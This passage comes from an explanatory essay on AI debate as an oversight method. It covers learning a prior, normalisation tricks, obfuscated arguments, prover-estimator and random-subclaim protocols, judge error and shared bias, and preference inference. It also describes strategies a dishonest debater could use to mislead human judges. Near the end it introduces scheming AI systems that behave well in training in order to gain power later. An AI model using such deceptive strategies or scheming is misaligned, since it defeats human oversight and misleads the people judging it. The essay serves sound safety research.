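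Shah also asked whether the same difficulty would affect debates about ordinary questions. Irving answered that people may be able to check debates about some questions but not others. Neither of them could say what a transcript of this debate would look like. Irving, who had thought about it longer, took this as evidence that a protocol may not exist, or may at least take work to find.

### Huskies and tomatoes

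Multiplying the probabilities of individual sentences gives the wrong result when the sentences repeat each other. Irving imagines a text with four sentences about huskies that say almost the same thing. The first describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that resembles a wolf. The others use "big" instead of "large", or describe huskies as "very similar" or "closely related" to wolves. A fifth sentence says that tomatoes are usually red.

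Suppose each sentence has a probability of 0.9. The four husky sentences are nearly equivalent, so the probability that all four are true is still about 0.9. Adding the tomato sentence, which is almost independent of them, lowers it to about 0.8. Multiplying all five probabilities would give 0.59.

Each sentence by itself carries a penalty of 0.15 bits. A debater could exploit this by splitting an opponent's claim into many paraphrases and asking the judge about each one separately. With 79 paraphrases of one claim, the overcount is almost 12 bits, equal to Alice's whole lead in the sensor debate. Irving compares such tricks to lying with statistics, because the debater picks statements that look independent to make their combination seem improbable.

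The judge would have trouble grouping the paraphrases and counting each group once, because a language model can turn one sentence into another in small steps. It represents sentences as points in a continuous space, and the points on a line between two sentences also correspond to sentences. Irving's list could therefore contain a long series of statements that leads gradually from huskies to tomatoes. *Notes on Learning the Prior* argues that we therefore can't assume each statement depends on only a few others, because any statement can have a very large number of close neighbours. It argues that we also can't assume statements fall into separate groups, because one can always find a statement between two groups that belongs partly to both.

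Sentences in these series can also contradict each other. One series that Bowman and colleagues generated in this way went directly from "i can't do it" to "i can do it". If z contained both, its probability would be zero, and halving would attribute the whole loss to whichever sentence came second. To avoid this, z would have to attach a probability to each statement instead of asserting all of them.

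### Whether small groups are enough

Irving calls the general version of this idea the n-way assumption. Under it, P(z) can be computed from the probabilities of all groups of n statements. For n = 2, the judge would only need to consider two statements at a time.

Taken literally, the assumption is false. *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows this with a four-sided die, and a small change to its example shows that the assumption fails even if the judge also knows each statement's individual probability. In the changed example, statement A is "the die shows 1 or 2", statement B is "the die shows 1 or 3", and there are two choices to compare for a third statement.

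| Third statement | Probability by itself | Together with A | Together with B | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The die shows 2 or 3" | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| "The die shows 1 or 4" | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

A and B are both true with probability 1/4 in either row, so the two rows match on the probability of every statement and every pair. But in the first row the three statements cannot all be true, while in the second they are all true whenever the die shows 1. A dishonest debater could therefore defend an impossible text by correctly citing the probability of every pair.

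The problem remains with larger groups. Suppose n coins are tossed, and each coin has the statement "this coin landed heads". One more statement is added, either "the number of heads is even" or "the number of heads is odd". Whichever is added, any n of the n + 1 statements behave like independent coin tosses. But when every coin shows heads, only one of the two parity statements can be true.

In *Approximate Inclusion-Exclusion*, Linial and Nisan worked out how accurately one can estimate, in the worst case, the chance that at least one of n events happens, given the probabilities of all combinations of up to K events. If K is below about √n, any estimate may be wrong by a factor of about n/K². Suppose a text makes 10,000 statements, and each event is one of those statements being wrong. A judge who considers up to ten statements at a time could then misjudge the chance that the text contains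 an error by a factor of about 100. Estimates become accurate only when K is well above 100, and few people can think about that many statements at once.

The situation is worse for P(z), the chance that no statement is wrong. One can calculate it by subtracting the chance of at least one error from 1, but *Computing the probability of intersection* (2025) notes that when P(z) is extremely small, even a good estimate of that chance can leave a huge relative error in P(z). If P(z) is 10^−30, misestimating the subtracted number by one part in a billion makes the answer worthless.

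*Computing the probability of intersection* proves that small groups are enough when each event is sufficiently improbable and depends on only a limited number of others. The necessary group size then grows only with the logarithm of n. A text made of many separate, nearly certain facts might meet these conditions, but Irving's husky sentences would not, because each depends on too many others.

Irving still hoped that some version of the assumption would work if the debaters chose the groups well. The model for this is a randomly moving particle, whose morning and afternoon positions are related. Someone who knows its position at noon, however, learns nothing more about its afternoon position from its morning position. Similarly, debaters might look for a few statements that account for the connection between two parts of a text. For two chapters about huskies, a sentence defining "husky"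 could be such a statement. Irving admitted having no precise version of this idea.

Shah worried that if the assumption is only approximately true, some misleading arguments will exploit the difference, and debaters will eventually find one as they become more capable. Shah saw three possible solutions: showing that no such arguments exist, showing that a slightly wrong prior does no harm, or increasing n as the debaters improve.

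Irving preferred a weaker form of the first, but had some doubt that learning the prior works at all. An approximation's error can have a limit that no amount of intelligence can exceed. In a well-designed calculation, for instance, nobody can find inputs that push the rounding error past a known limit. If someone could prove a similar limit for groups of statements, say 5 bits, the judge could safely act on a 12-bit lead. No one has proved such a limit for texts like z.

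In a later comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Irving doubted that a model could explain its statistical beliefs to people without some simplifying assumption. Developers would then need the gap between the simplified probabilities and the model's knowledge to be smaller than their safety margin, or they would have to restrict the model to acting on knowledge that people can interpret.

### Lying via normalisation

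Probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities have to add up to 1. Making sure they do is called normalisation, and a single debate may be too short to check it. Suppose everyone agrees that the sensor will switch exactly once next year. In a debate about March, Bob says there is a 30% chance that it switches that month. In a debate about April, he says 30% for April, and so on for each month. Each number may sound reasonable, but the twelve add up to 360%.

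Irving calls this strategy "lie via normalization". His example is an extremely long loop of statements, each similar to the next. Any one debate can cover only part of the loop, so a debater can claim that whichever part is under discussion is highly probable, even though the claims would be inconsistent around the whole loop.

The judge could easily catch Bob by asking him to divide 100% between the two halves of the year, then between quarters, and so on, just as Alice had to divide her count of primes. This works because the months don't overlap and everyone can list them. The statements in Irving's loop do overlap, and there may be far too many to list. If people judge only small groups of statements, turning their judgments into probabilities generally requires summing over every combination of true and false, and a hundred statements have 2^100 combinations.

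Irving thought that a working version of learning the prior would have to estimate this total, perhaps by sampling. Someone could ask Bob about randomly chosen days in separate debates. If his answers averaged 1%, they would imply a total of about 365% for the year, and training could lower his estimates. Sampling works less well if a few rare statements account for most of the probability, because a random sample will probably miss them.

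Debates can also contradict each other about facts. Irving borrows an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, without vouching for the economics. In the example, stimulus spending makes sense only if supply responds strongly to price, and higher minimum wages make sense only if it does not. A debater could support both policies in separate debates without having to resolve the contradiction.

Debaters can already catch contradictions within one debate by cross-examining copies of the opponent that cannot communicate with each other and quoting any answers that conflict. Hubinger suggests extending this to the zeroth debater, his term for the model before it has seen the current question. A debater could then point out that the opponent would have said something incompatible in another debate. In the sensor debate, Alice could ask Bob's model which description language it would use for a different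 sensor. If it chose language A whenever A suited its side, the judge would learn something about Bob's reasons for preferring B.

Cross-examination can expose a contradiction only if it fits into a transcript, as two conflicting answers or twelve monthly figures do. But a debater who overstates each of a million probabilities by 0.001% may never give two answers that look inconsistent side by side. Hubinger acknowledges this limitation in market making, a related proposal in which a model predicts what a person will come to believe. Market making also cannot correct an inconsistency that is too spread out to show to a person. Transcripts could link to longer explanations, but the person would still read only a small part of them.

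### A sum over programs that debaters can split

A program either prints the right readings or it doesn't, so weights on programs are much easier to divide than judgments of plausibility. Suppose the judge accepts language A and considers only programs of up to 20 bits that finish within 1,000 steps. The probability that the sensor reads 1 on day 61 is then

W1 / (W0 + W1),

where W0 is the total weight of the programs that print sixty 0s followed by another 0, and W1 is the total weight of those that print sixty 0s followed by a 1. The denominator is the normalising sum. To avoid fractions, give a 20-bit program a weight of 1 and double the weight for each bit saved, so that Alice's 8-bit program has a weight of 4096.

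Suppose Bob says that 64 programs of 20 bits predict a 1, and Alice says only one does. If Alice's 8-bit program is the only one that predicts a 0, the probability of a 1 is about 1.5% according to Bob and 0.02% according to Alice. The judge asks Bob how many of his 64 programs begin with 0 and how many begin with 1. Alice disputes one of the two numbers, Bob splits that group by the second bit, and so on. After 20 rounds they disagree about one program, and the judge runs it for 1,000 steps.

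Splitting works here for the same reasons it worked for counting primes. No program belongs to two groups, the weights are whole numbers that add exactly, and the last test doesn't depend on any other program. For programs of up to 100 bits, the debate takes about 100 rounds, whereas running all of them would take millions of years. If a single run is too long to watch, the debaters can split the run too by stating the contents of the computer's memory halfway through. These programs involve no randomness, so the earlier problem with simulations doesn't arise.

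This is an instance of a general theorem by Irving and colleagues, who prove that debates with a moderate number of moves can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem assumes perfect play, which here requires Bob to know the correct number for every group. With 2^100 programs, no real debater would. Researchers have designed other protocols for debaters with limited computing power. The time limit is also essential, because without it the judge might wait forever for the last program to print something.

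The same procedure does not work for a person's prior, because nobody could score a complete text as long as a library. The debaters could in principle add up a person's scores for all possible texts and split the sum by first word, second word and so on, but each branch would end in one such text. If they split the text itself instead, they again need the probability of a sentence given everything before it.

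### The judgment that remains

The debaters can leave out most of the text if their versions of it differ in only one sentence. Let r be everything the two texts have in common, s Alice's sentence and s′ Bob's. Then

P(r, s) / P(r, s′) = P(s | r) / P(s′ | r).

The probability of r cancels, so nobody needs to know whether it is 10^−30 or 10^−24. Barnes's suggestion of asking people only for comparisons works best in this situation.

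But the phrase "given r" still allows the arbitrarily complicated interactions that worried the commenter on Barnes's post. Suppose r includes the sensor's manual, which mentions a 60-day trial licence on page 400, and a sales record on page 700, which shows that the buyer paid for a permanent one. Bob quotes the manual, and Alice replies with the sales record. Debaters can find such passages, and the judge can take them all into account as long as only a few matter.

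Even then, the judge has to decide how likely it is that a sensor with a permanent licence would switch after exactly 60 days. The debaters could split this question too. If the judge thinks that one such sensor in 20 ever switches, and that one switch in 200 would happen after exactly 60 days, the probability is one in 4,000. Two questions may be easier to answer than one, but the judge still has to estimate how plausible something is, given what they already know, to answer each. Another judge might just as sincerely answer one in 20 to the second question, which would make Bob's hypothesis ten times more probable.

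## Errors that neither debater can locate

Splitting a claim helps only if someone can tell which part to dispute. When Alice miscounted the primes, Bob could always say which half of her count was wrong. If he knew only that her total was wrong, he would have to guess at every split. To find a single error among a million numbers, he would have to guess right twenty times in a row, which would happen in about one debate in a million. A dishonest debater can put an opponent in this position on purpose.

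### How the problem came up

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people about physics problems, such as one about a ball on a string. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had missed at least one easy physics question. Dishonest debaters at first got away with evasive or ambiguous answers, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to prevent this. But a dishonest debater could also often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard for anyone to find, and they found no rule that prevented this.

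To build an argument whose errors neither side can locate, a debater picks a relevant subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. They assume it is true and pick another. After many steps, either they are defending something true or they have made enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

A version in formal logic shows why the error is hard to find. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a claim A that both debaters consider 50% likely, and asserts "A" and "if A, then F". The second claim is false only when A is true and F is false, so exactly one of her claims is false. Bob can't tell which without knowing whether A is true. Alice can split each claim again the same way, using a new 50% claim each time, which gives four claims, one of them false. After seven rounds there are 128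 claims, each with a 99.2% chance of being true.

Barnes and Christiano also give an example with prime numbers. Fast tests can show that a large number is not prime without finding its factors. Suppose Bob uses one on a 617-digit number and reports that it is not prime. Alice says it is prime, because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. Bob knows that one of these statements is false, but finding out which would be a step towards factoring the number, and RSA encryption relies on such factoring being too hard. Alice can also copy his reply by saying that some step in the proof behind his test must be wrong, though she doesn't know which.

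An argument of this kind is called an obfuscated argument, meaning a false argument split into many subclaims so that neither debater can find the false one. Barnes and Christiano doubt that the prime example would fool a judge for long, because factoring a number is so clearly harder than testing whether it is prime. They had no such way to expose the obfuscated physics arguments, because honest physics arguments were also long and a few errors could ruin them too. In two honest arguments they mapped out, the debaters' largest disagreement about any final step was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

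A commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the argument looks suspicious. Barnes replied that an expert may be suspicious only because they have worked on many physics problems and this approach feels messy, which is hard to justify to a layperson. Debate is better at checking step-by-step reasoning than knowledge that comes from seeing many examples. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would expose its flaws. The argument must be either small enough for those checks to find a single flaw or robust enough to fail only if it has many.

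*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) considers letting Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question she claims she can. Bob multiplies two primes of his own choosing and asks a fresh copy of Alice which range contains a factor. If the copy can't answer, Alice probably can't answer for the original number either. But for some cryptographic puzzles, nobody can make up a realistic example together with its solution. The copy could also say "I don't know". This would count against Alice only if the two questions were equally hard, which nobody knew how to establish.

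### A hundred lengths and one wrong entry

A sum of description lengths can hide an error in the same way. Suppose Alice splits a background text into 100 parts and states how many bits each takes given the earlier parts. Her figures total 2,990 bits. Both debaters agree that Bob's rival text takes 2,996 bits, so Alice seems to lead by 6 bits, or odds of 64 to 1. But one part she puts at 30 bits really takes 40. Her true total is 3,000 bits, so Bob should be ahead by 4 bits, or odds of 16 to 1.

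Bob may have good reason to think that 2,990 is too low. Perhaps he has seen thousands of similar texts and nearly all of them took more. From that experience he can judge the total but not any particular part. Under the halving protocol he therefore has to guess which half contains the error, and after about seven guesses he has roughly a 1% chance of having reached the entry that contains it.

If he instead spreads his doubt evenly, he and Alice differ by only 0.1 bits per part, too little for the judge to tell who is right.

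### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a debate in which Bob does not have to find the error. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and in the last round a person judges whether the remaining claim is true.

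Apart from a scaling factor, Alice's score in each round is

a × (outcome − p),

where p is Bob's probability for the current claim. The number a is 1 if Alice says that p is too low, −1 if she says it is too high, and 0 if she accepts it. The outcome is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. In the last round the person supplies the outcome. Before that, the protocol draws it at random using Bob's own probabilities for the subclaims, so Bob loses points if his numbers in one round contradict those in the previous round. Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. Alice also gets an initial reward that is larger on average the more probable Bob considers her answer. The stakes rise each round, so an honest Alice can recover earlier losses once Bob's numbers give him away.

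In the example with 100 lengths, Bob can say that exactly one entry is wrong and give each a 99% chance of being right. He has now denied Alice's lead without saying where the error is. To profit, Alice must find a number of his that is off. If she picks an entry and says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 when the entry is right and loses 0.99 when it is wrong. Since she is guessing too, she breaks even:

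0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this in general. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob can produce a set of probabilities that she can't distinguish from the true ones, using only moderately more computation than she does. In the proof, Bob starts by giving every combination of answers the same probability. Whenever Alice could exploit a pattern in his errors, his probabilities are corrected slightly, and a limited number of corrections is enough.

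Nobody can carry out these corrections, because they require the true answers. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but training would still have to find it. The bound on Bob's computation also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per split, so Alice would have to divide her text into a few large parts and then divide those, instead of presenting 100 subclaims at once.

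Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Irving says the guarantee should not hold if Alice is a much stronger model. For example, if only Alice knew the secret seed behind an encrypted record, she could find mistakes in Bob's probabilities that he could not avoid.

### What stability requires

The same strategy lets Bob deny a true claim. Suppose all 100 of Alice's lengths are right and she leads by 6 bits. Bob again says that exactly one is wrong and gives each a 99% chance of being right. Alice now knows that every one of his probabilities is too low, but each is off by only 0.01. She can win very little by pointing this out, even though Bob is wrong about who leads.

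The protocol therefore needs honest arguments to be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims do not reverse the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever Bob's probability for each subclaim is within ε of the truth, his probability for the conclusion is within ρ × ε of it. Alice's 6-bit lead has ρ = 100, because errors of 0.01 can add up to an error of 1. Stable arguments rely on many pieces of evidence without needing all of them. For example, a programmer could defend code with many tests, so that Bob can doubt each test a little without doubting the code much.

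A dishonest Alice gains nothing from an unstable argument, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. But an honest Alice who has no stable argument may lose even if both debaters know she is right. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example, since one false step can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving those to proof-checking software.

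In July 2026 a corrected version of the paper changed how it measures Bob's errors. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who found and fixed the mistake in the original, joined as authors. The original compared the truth with Bob's conditional probability for each subclaim, given the answers to the earlier ones. The correction uses his marginal probability for each subclaim, taken by itself.

Suppose 99 published papers all support Alice's claim, and the claim is true if most of them are right. Bob says there is a 1% chance that all 99 are wrong together. His probability for each paper is off by only 0.01, but his conditional probabilities are far off, because he says that if the first paper is wrong, the others certainly are too. If Bob had to keep every conditional probability within 0.01 of the truth, he could assign almost no probability to 50 papers being wrong at once, and his error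 about the conclusion would be close to zero. Under the corrected measure, his error about the conclusion is 0.01, as large as his error about each paper.

The original definition required errors to shrink on their way up to the conclusion, so ρ was below 1. Barnes pointed out in the comments on the 2025 post that this excluded every argument in which errors can accumulate. With marginal probabilities, errors cannot shrink, so ρ is at least 1, and the corrected version lets them grow by a factor of ρ in each round. This weakens the reward for honesty, so an argument with d rounds takes on the order of ρ^d debates to produce a useful training signal.

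### Picking a subclaim at random

The corrected protocol still has two weaknesses. It rewards honesty only on average over many questions, not on each one, and Bob's best strategy depends on what Alice does. Li and colleagues removed both weaknesses in October 2026 with a simpler protocol. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then either show that Alice's conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case she loses at once, or pick a subclaim at random and continue the debate there.

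Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers on a question support her claim, and the judge will accept the claim if a majority do. If the claim is false, at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of all the papers must be ones she has misreported. Bob picks a paper at random from those she counts as supporting her, and the chance that he picks a misreported one is at least

(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

Bob doesn't need to know anything about the papers to do this. But if Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support her, one misreported paper is enough to reverse the majority, and Bob's chance of picking that paper falls to 1 in 50.

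Li and colleagues measure this with fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the theory of how many questions an algorithm must ask. Give each subclaim i a weight t_i of zero or more, so that every set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total is the fractional block sensitivity:

ρ = min Σ t_i.

Bob then picks subclaim i with probability t_i / ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false subclaims have a total weight of at least 1, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. The value of ρ is 4 when two thirds of the papers support Alice and 50 when 50 out of 99 do. If the conclusion needs all n subclaims to be true, ρ equals n. The corrected prover-estimator paper proves that an argument is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ.

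The rules set a limit on ρ in advance, and Bob objects if Alice exceeds it. A debate with d rounds catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d, so a judge who wants to be nearly certain must repeat the debate on the order of ρ^d times a logarithmic factor. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, ρ^d is 64, whereas checking everything would take 970,299 judgments if each round had 99 subclaims. An honest Alice with a suitable argument always wins, and Bob should follow the same procedure however Alice plays.

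A matching lower bound shows that no protocol can do much better with the same arguments. Suppose a judge makes m checks on an argument whose sensitivity is at least ρ in every round. Li and colleagues show that some set of final answers would reverse the conclusion if changed, and that the judge's checks include any of those answers with probability at most m/ρ^d. A judge who makes few checks will therefore usually see the same thing whether or not those answers are false. To be right 90% of the time when ρ^d is 64, the judge needs at least 52 checks, even if Bob is honest and the judge can see the whole argument.

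This bound assumes that the judge can check a final claim only by asking a person. It does not apply if there is another way to check, such as running a program. Li and colleagues think progress beyond their protocol will require relaxing this assumption, but they find it hard to imagine debaters reading human judgment as they would read code.

### Wide and narrow margins

Neither protocol was designed for description lengths, but an example shows how they would apply. Suppose Alice's text has 100 parts, and she can't understate any of them by more than 10 bits. If she claims a lead of 60 bits when she has none, she must have understated at least six parts, so a part picked at random for checking will be false at least 6% of the time. If she claims only 6 bits, one false part is enough, and the chance can be as low as 1%.

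| Claimed lead | Fewest false parts | Chance that one check finds one | Parts to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bits | 1 | 1% | 95 |
| 12 bits | 2 | 2% | 78 |
| 60 bits | 6 | 6% | 39 |
| 300 bits | 30 | 30% | 9 |

To confirm a lead of 6 bits, the judge has to read nearly the whole text, which debate was supposed to avoid, while a lead of 300 bits takes nine random checks. Random checks can therefore confirm only a wide margin. Alice's 12-bit lead in the sensor debate would be narrow if it depended on 100 judgments like these.

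The sensitivity ρ is 100/6, or about 17, for the 60-bit lead and 100 for the 6-bit lead. If the rules allowed a ρ of at most 20, Alice could defend the 60-bit lead but would lose the 6-bit lead as soon as Bob objected, even if all her figures were right. Prover-estimator debate gives the same result. To deny the 60-bit lead, Bob has to say that at least six parts are wrong, so his probabilities must express an average doubt of at least 6% per part. An honest Alice has more to gain by challenging that doubt than by challenging the 1% doubt that is enough to deny the 6-bit lead.

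Splitting the text differently doesn't help the narrow lead. If Alice halves the text each time, both halves have to be right, so ρ is only 2 per round, but she needs seven rounds to get down to single parts, and 2^7 is 128. If each of the 100 parts is itself too long to judge and needs a second split with the same safety margin, the chance of finding an error falls to 0.36% for the wide lead and 0.01% for the narrow one.

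Without the limit of 10 bits per part, Alice could hide all 60 bits in one place. For program lengths, the judge could get such a limit because any part can be written out in full. If that takes 40 bits and Alice claims 30, she can't be understating the part by more than 10. If Alice could hide up to 60 bits in one part and up to 10 in each of the other 99, Bob should check the first part six times as often as any other, which gives him at least a 5.7% chance of finding an error. A person's sense of plausibility has no similar limit, since a sentence can seem arbitrarily unlikely.

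### When the judge makes mistakes

So far the judge has recognised every false part on sight. Suppose instead that the judge wrongly rejects one correct part in 50. Over 39 checks, an honest Alice would then be falsely accused at least once 55% of the time. The judge could ask for a second opinion before declaring her dishonest, but every check would then take more work.

The problem gets worse if the debaters learn from the verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who don't know in advance which answers are right and can learn only from the judge's verdicts. In one example, the right answer is the same for every question, and the debaters only need to find out whether it is yes or no. Each question allows four exchanges of arguments, three of which lead the judge to the right answer. Debaters who choose exchanges at random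 and go with the majority of past verdicts make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many questions they face.

Now suppose the judge gets a random third of the debates wrong, whatever the debaters say. The right verdict then appears with probability

2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2,

so the verdicts contain no information. The debaters will be wrong half the time, however long they train.

Let M be the best learner's worst-case number of mistakes when the judge never errs. Lechner and colleagues prove that, for some problems, k misjudged debates raise this number to the order of k × M. They also give a method that makes at most 16 × k × M mistakes on average. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label for each example, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes, plus terms that grow more slowly. The judge's errors can multiply M in debate because only one argument may reveal the right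 answer. In the proof's construction, the debaters have to find that argument among 4M candidates. If the judge fails to recognise it the first k times, they have to try each candidate more than k times before they can rule it out.

These are worst-case results for debaters who cooperate to find the answer. A particular dispute about simplicity may be much easier to judge. But a judge who assesses plausibility probably makes more mistakes than one who checks whether 15 is prime.

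### A bias that every judgment shares

Alice can also hide an error by splitting it into pieces too small to notice. Instead of understating six parts by 10 bits each, she can understate all 100 by 0.6 bits each, for the same total of 60. Every check now examines a false part, but to catch the error the judge would have to notice that a sentence is only two thirds as probable as Alice says.

If the judge's errors are independent, averaging many judgments reduces the error. If a single judgment is typically off by 3 bits in either direction, the average of 100 judgments is typically off by only 0.3 bits, so an average understatement of 0.6 bits would start to be noticeable. Alice's figures would look slightly low across the whole text, although nobody could say that any particular figure was wrong.

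Averaging does not help if all the judgments are wrong in the same direction. Suppose people find each of the 100 sentences in Alice's text 0.6 bits more plausible than they should, perhaps because the text describes something familiar. If Alice honestly predicts their judgments, her total will be 60 bits too low. The judge will agree with her figure for any sentence they check, because the judgment they compare it with has the same bias. Checking all 100 sentences, or asking a thousand people who share the bias, would not reveal the error. The bias would cancel only if it made Bob's text look more plausible by the same amount.

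In Li and colleagues' protocol, an error is a disagreement with human judgment, so a mistake that everyone makes does not count as an error. Charlie Steiner raised a related worry in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. If people rate claims with a positive tone as more probable, Alice can exploit this because she writes the subclaims. Bob must then either contradict the judge or adopt inconsistent judgments, and Alice can score against him either way.

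Irving replied that debate speeds up a very large evaluation in which people would judge every branch of the argument. If people are systematically biased, that full evaluation may give the wrong answer, and a protocol that reproduces its result faster will then be wrong too. Irving hoped that some protocols could resist certain kinds of systematic error. To discover a shared bias, people would need evidence that doesn't depend on their judgments, such as later sensor readings.

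## Three simplicity disputes that people have argued out

The sensor case is invented, but people have argued about serious questions in the same terms. Three of these disputes concern what a person wants, what goals an AI system learns, and what quantum mechanics implies about the world. None of them had a judge or ended in agreement.

### Inferring what a person wants

Suppose a shopper writes down a large number and then offers an unusually high price for chocolates. Psychologists call this anchoring. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. Two explanations fit the shopper's behaviour equally well. Most observers would say that the shopper wants chocolate at a fair price and that seeing the number distorted the offer, but the shopper may truly want to pay more after seeing a large number.

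Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a simplicity prior cannot separate such explanations. They describe a person using three objects:

- The policy π gives the person's action in every situation.
- The reward function R gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1, which represents what the person wants.
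- The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all of the person's reasoning, including the mistakes.

A pair (p, R) fits the person's behaviour if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that an AI system already knows the person's whole policy π, so it can learn nothing more by watching, whereas Alice and Bob could get more evidence by waiting for day 61.

Many absurd pairs also fit. Armstrong and Mindermann call these degenerate and give three examples.

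| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about the shopper |
|---|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Wants exactly what they do |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Always does what they least want |

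To show that these pairs are short, take the shortest pair that fits. Running its planner on its reward function produces π, and a small routine can then wrap π in any of the three forms. If these conversions take at most c bits,

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(shortest pair that fits) + c.

Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if the conversions never add more than c bits. They need this condition because someone could design a language in which the person's real pair is written as the single symbol 0.

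Another conversion reverses the person's preferences. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π,

so a person who wants R and a person who wants the exact opposite can behave identically. Reversing the signs twice restores the original pair, so the two pairs differ in length by at most c bits.

If nothing is known about the planner, then whatever an AI system does on the person's behalf, some reward function that fits the person's behavior makes the system's loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

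The theorem still allows a simplicity prior to favor the real preferences. If c is 12 bits, the real preferences could be 4096 times as probable as their exact opposite, so pairs of "comparable complexity" can have very different priors. Whether the prior favors the real pair over all others depends on whether that pair is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann think it is much longer than the shortest, but they present this as a conjecture.

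They give several reasons. A real pair has to include the exact size of every bias and the reason anchoring seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. What people consider irrational varies between cultures, and their judgments about their own values can change with the order of the questions. People have thought about rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule that derives someone's preferences from their behaviour.

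### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo accepted the construction but argued that Occam's razor may be enough. Perhaps the shortest program for the policy works by running the real planner on the real reward function. Every degenerate pair contains π, so the shortest way to write one would then be to write the real pair and add the wrapping. A search that started with the shortest programs would find the real pair first. Kokotajlo claimed only that the arguments for the conjecture do not rule this out, because the real pair can be extremely long and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour.

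Kokotajlo also applied the argument to physics, which explains the history of the world using laws and initial conditions. A degenerate law can produce the same history from any initial conditions, and it need not be much longer than the shortest combination of laws and initial conditions that works. If this were enough to defeat Occam's razor, it would defeat it in physics too. Armstrong replied that physicists are trying to predict events, whereas splitting a policy into preferences and mistakes goes a step further, and no prediction can test that step. Kokotajlo answered that physicists also need the right split between laws and initial conditions, for instance to say what would have happened if someone had published the nuclear launch codes.

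Armstrong's strongest argument compares two compressed files. One unpacks into the policy, and the other into the policy plus a record of how far each action falls short of what the person wants. If the record is complicated and the policy doesn't determine it in some simple way, the second file must be longer. Kokotajlo replied that this assumes the point in dispute, because if the shortest program for the policy already contains the person's real preferences and decision process, adding the record makes the file barely longer.

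The chain rule for description lengths shows exactly where they disagree. Since a pair determines the policy,

K(p, R) ≈ K(π) + K(p, R | π).

The last term is the number of bits needed to identify the real pair once you know everything the person would do. Armstrong thinks it is large, while Kokotajlo's hypothesis requires it to be close to zero. Suppose identifying the real pair takes 12 yes-or-no decisions about what counts as a mistake, and the person's behaviour settles none of them. The real pair then takes 12 more bits to describe than the policy, the same as a degenerate pair whose wrapping takes 12 bits.

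In a debate, Kokotajlo's side could show a program that produces the policy from a planner and a reward function. The opponent could convert that program into a degenerate pair, but the result would normally be a little longer. To win, the opponent would need a program for the policy that was shorter than the original. Neither side can do this yet, because nobody has a program that reproduces everything a person would do.

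Even with such programs, the debaters would have to agree on which pair is the real one. Armstrong and Mindermann define a reasonable pair as one that matches human judgments about rationality, and say that an exact definition would probably solve the whole problem. Armstrong says that two bits would rule out the three degenerate pairs, but that others almost as bad would replace them. Anyone who ruled those out too would end up specifying the real pair by hand.

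Kokotajlo gives the example of someone who says they care about the poor but gives little, and does so conspicuously. "They want to look caring" is a simpler explanation than "they care, but a series of biases gets in the way". Some people would accept the simpler explanation, but others would say it misses what the person really wants. Kokotajlo also expects better theories of the brain to describe many components instead of one planner and one reward function. People would then have to argue about which components an AI system should be faithful to, and they could not settle that by counting bits.

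### Whether scheming goals are simpler

A scheming AI system behaves well in training because it expects this to help it gain power later. An honest system may behave the same way, so the training data fit both, as with the two rules for spotting huskies. Developers train a neural network by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Which kind of system they get may depend on what this process favours.

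Evan Hubinger illustrates this in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* with a network that learns to sort objects into two classes. Its training examples fit both a rule based on color and a rule based on shape. When the colors are swapped, the network always sorts by color. Hubinger then asks whether a scheming AI system or an honest one is simpler. Almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming, so training can produce a schemer with a very simple goal. An honest system needs the particular goal its developers intended, which may be complicated.

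Joe Carlsmith examines this argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether training will produce such systems. In Hubinger's simplified model, the length of a system is

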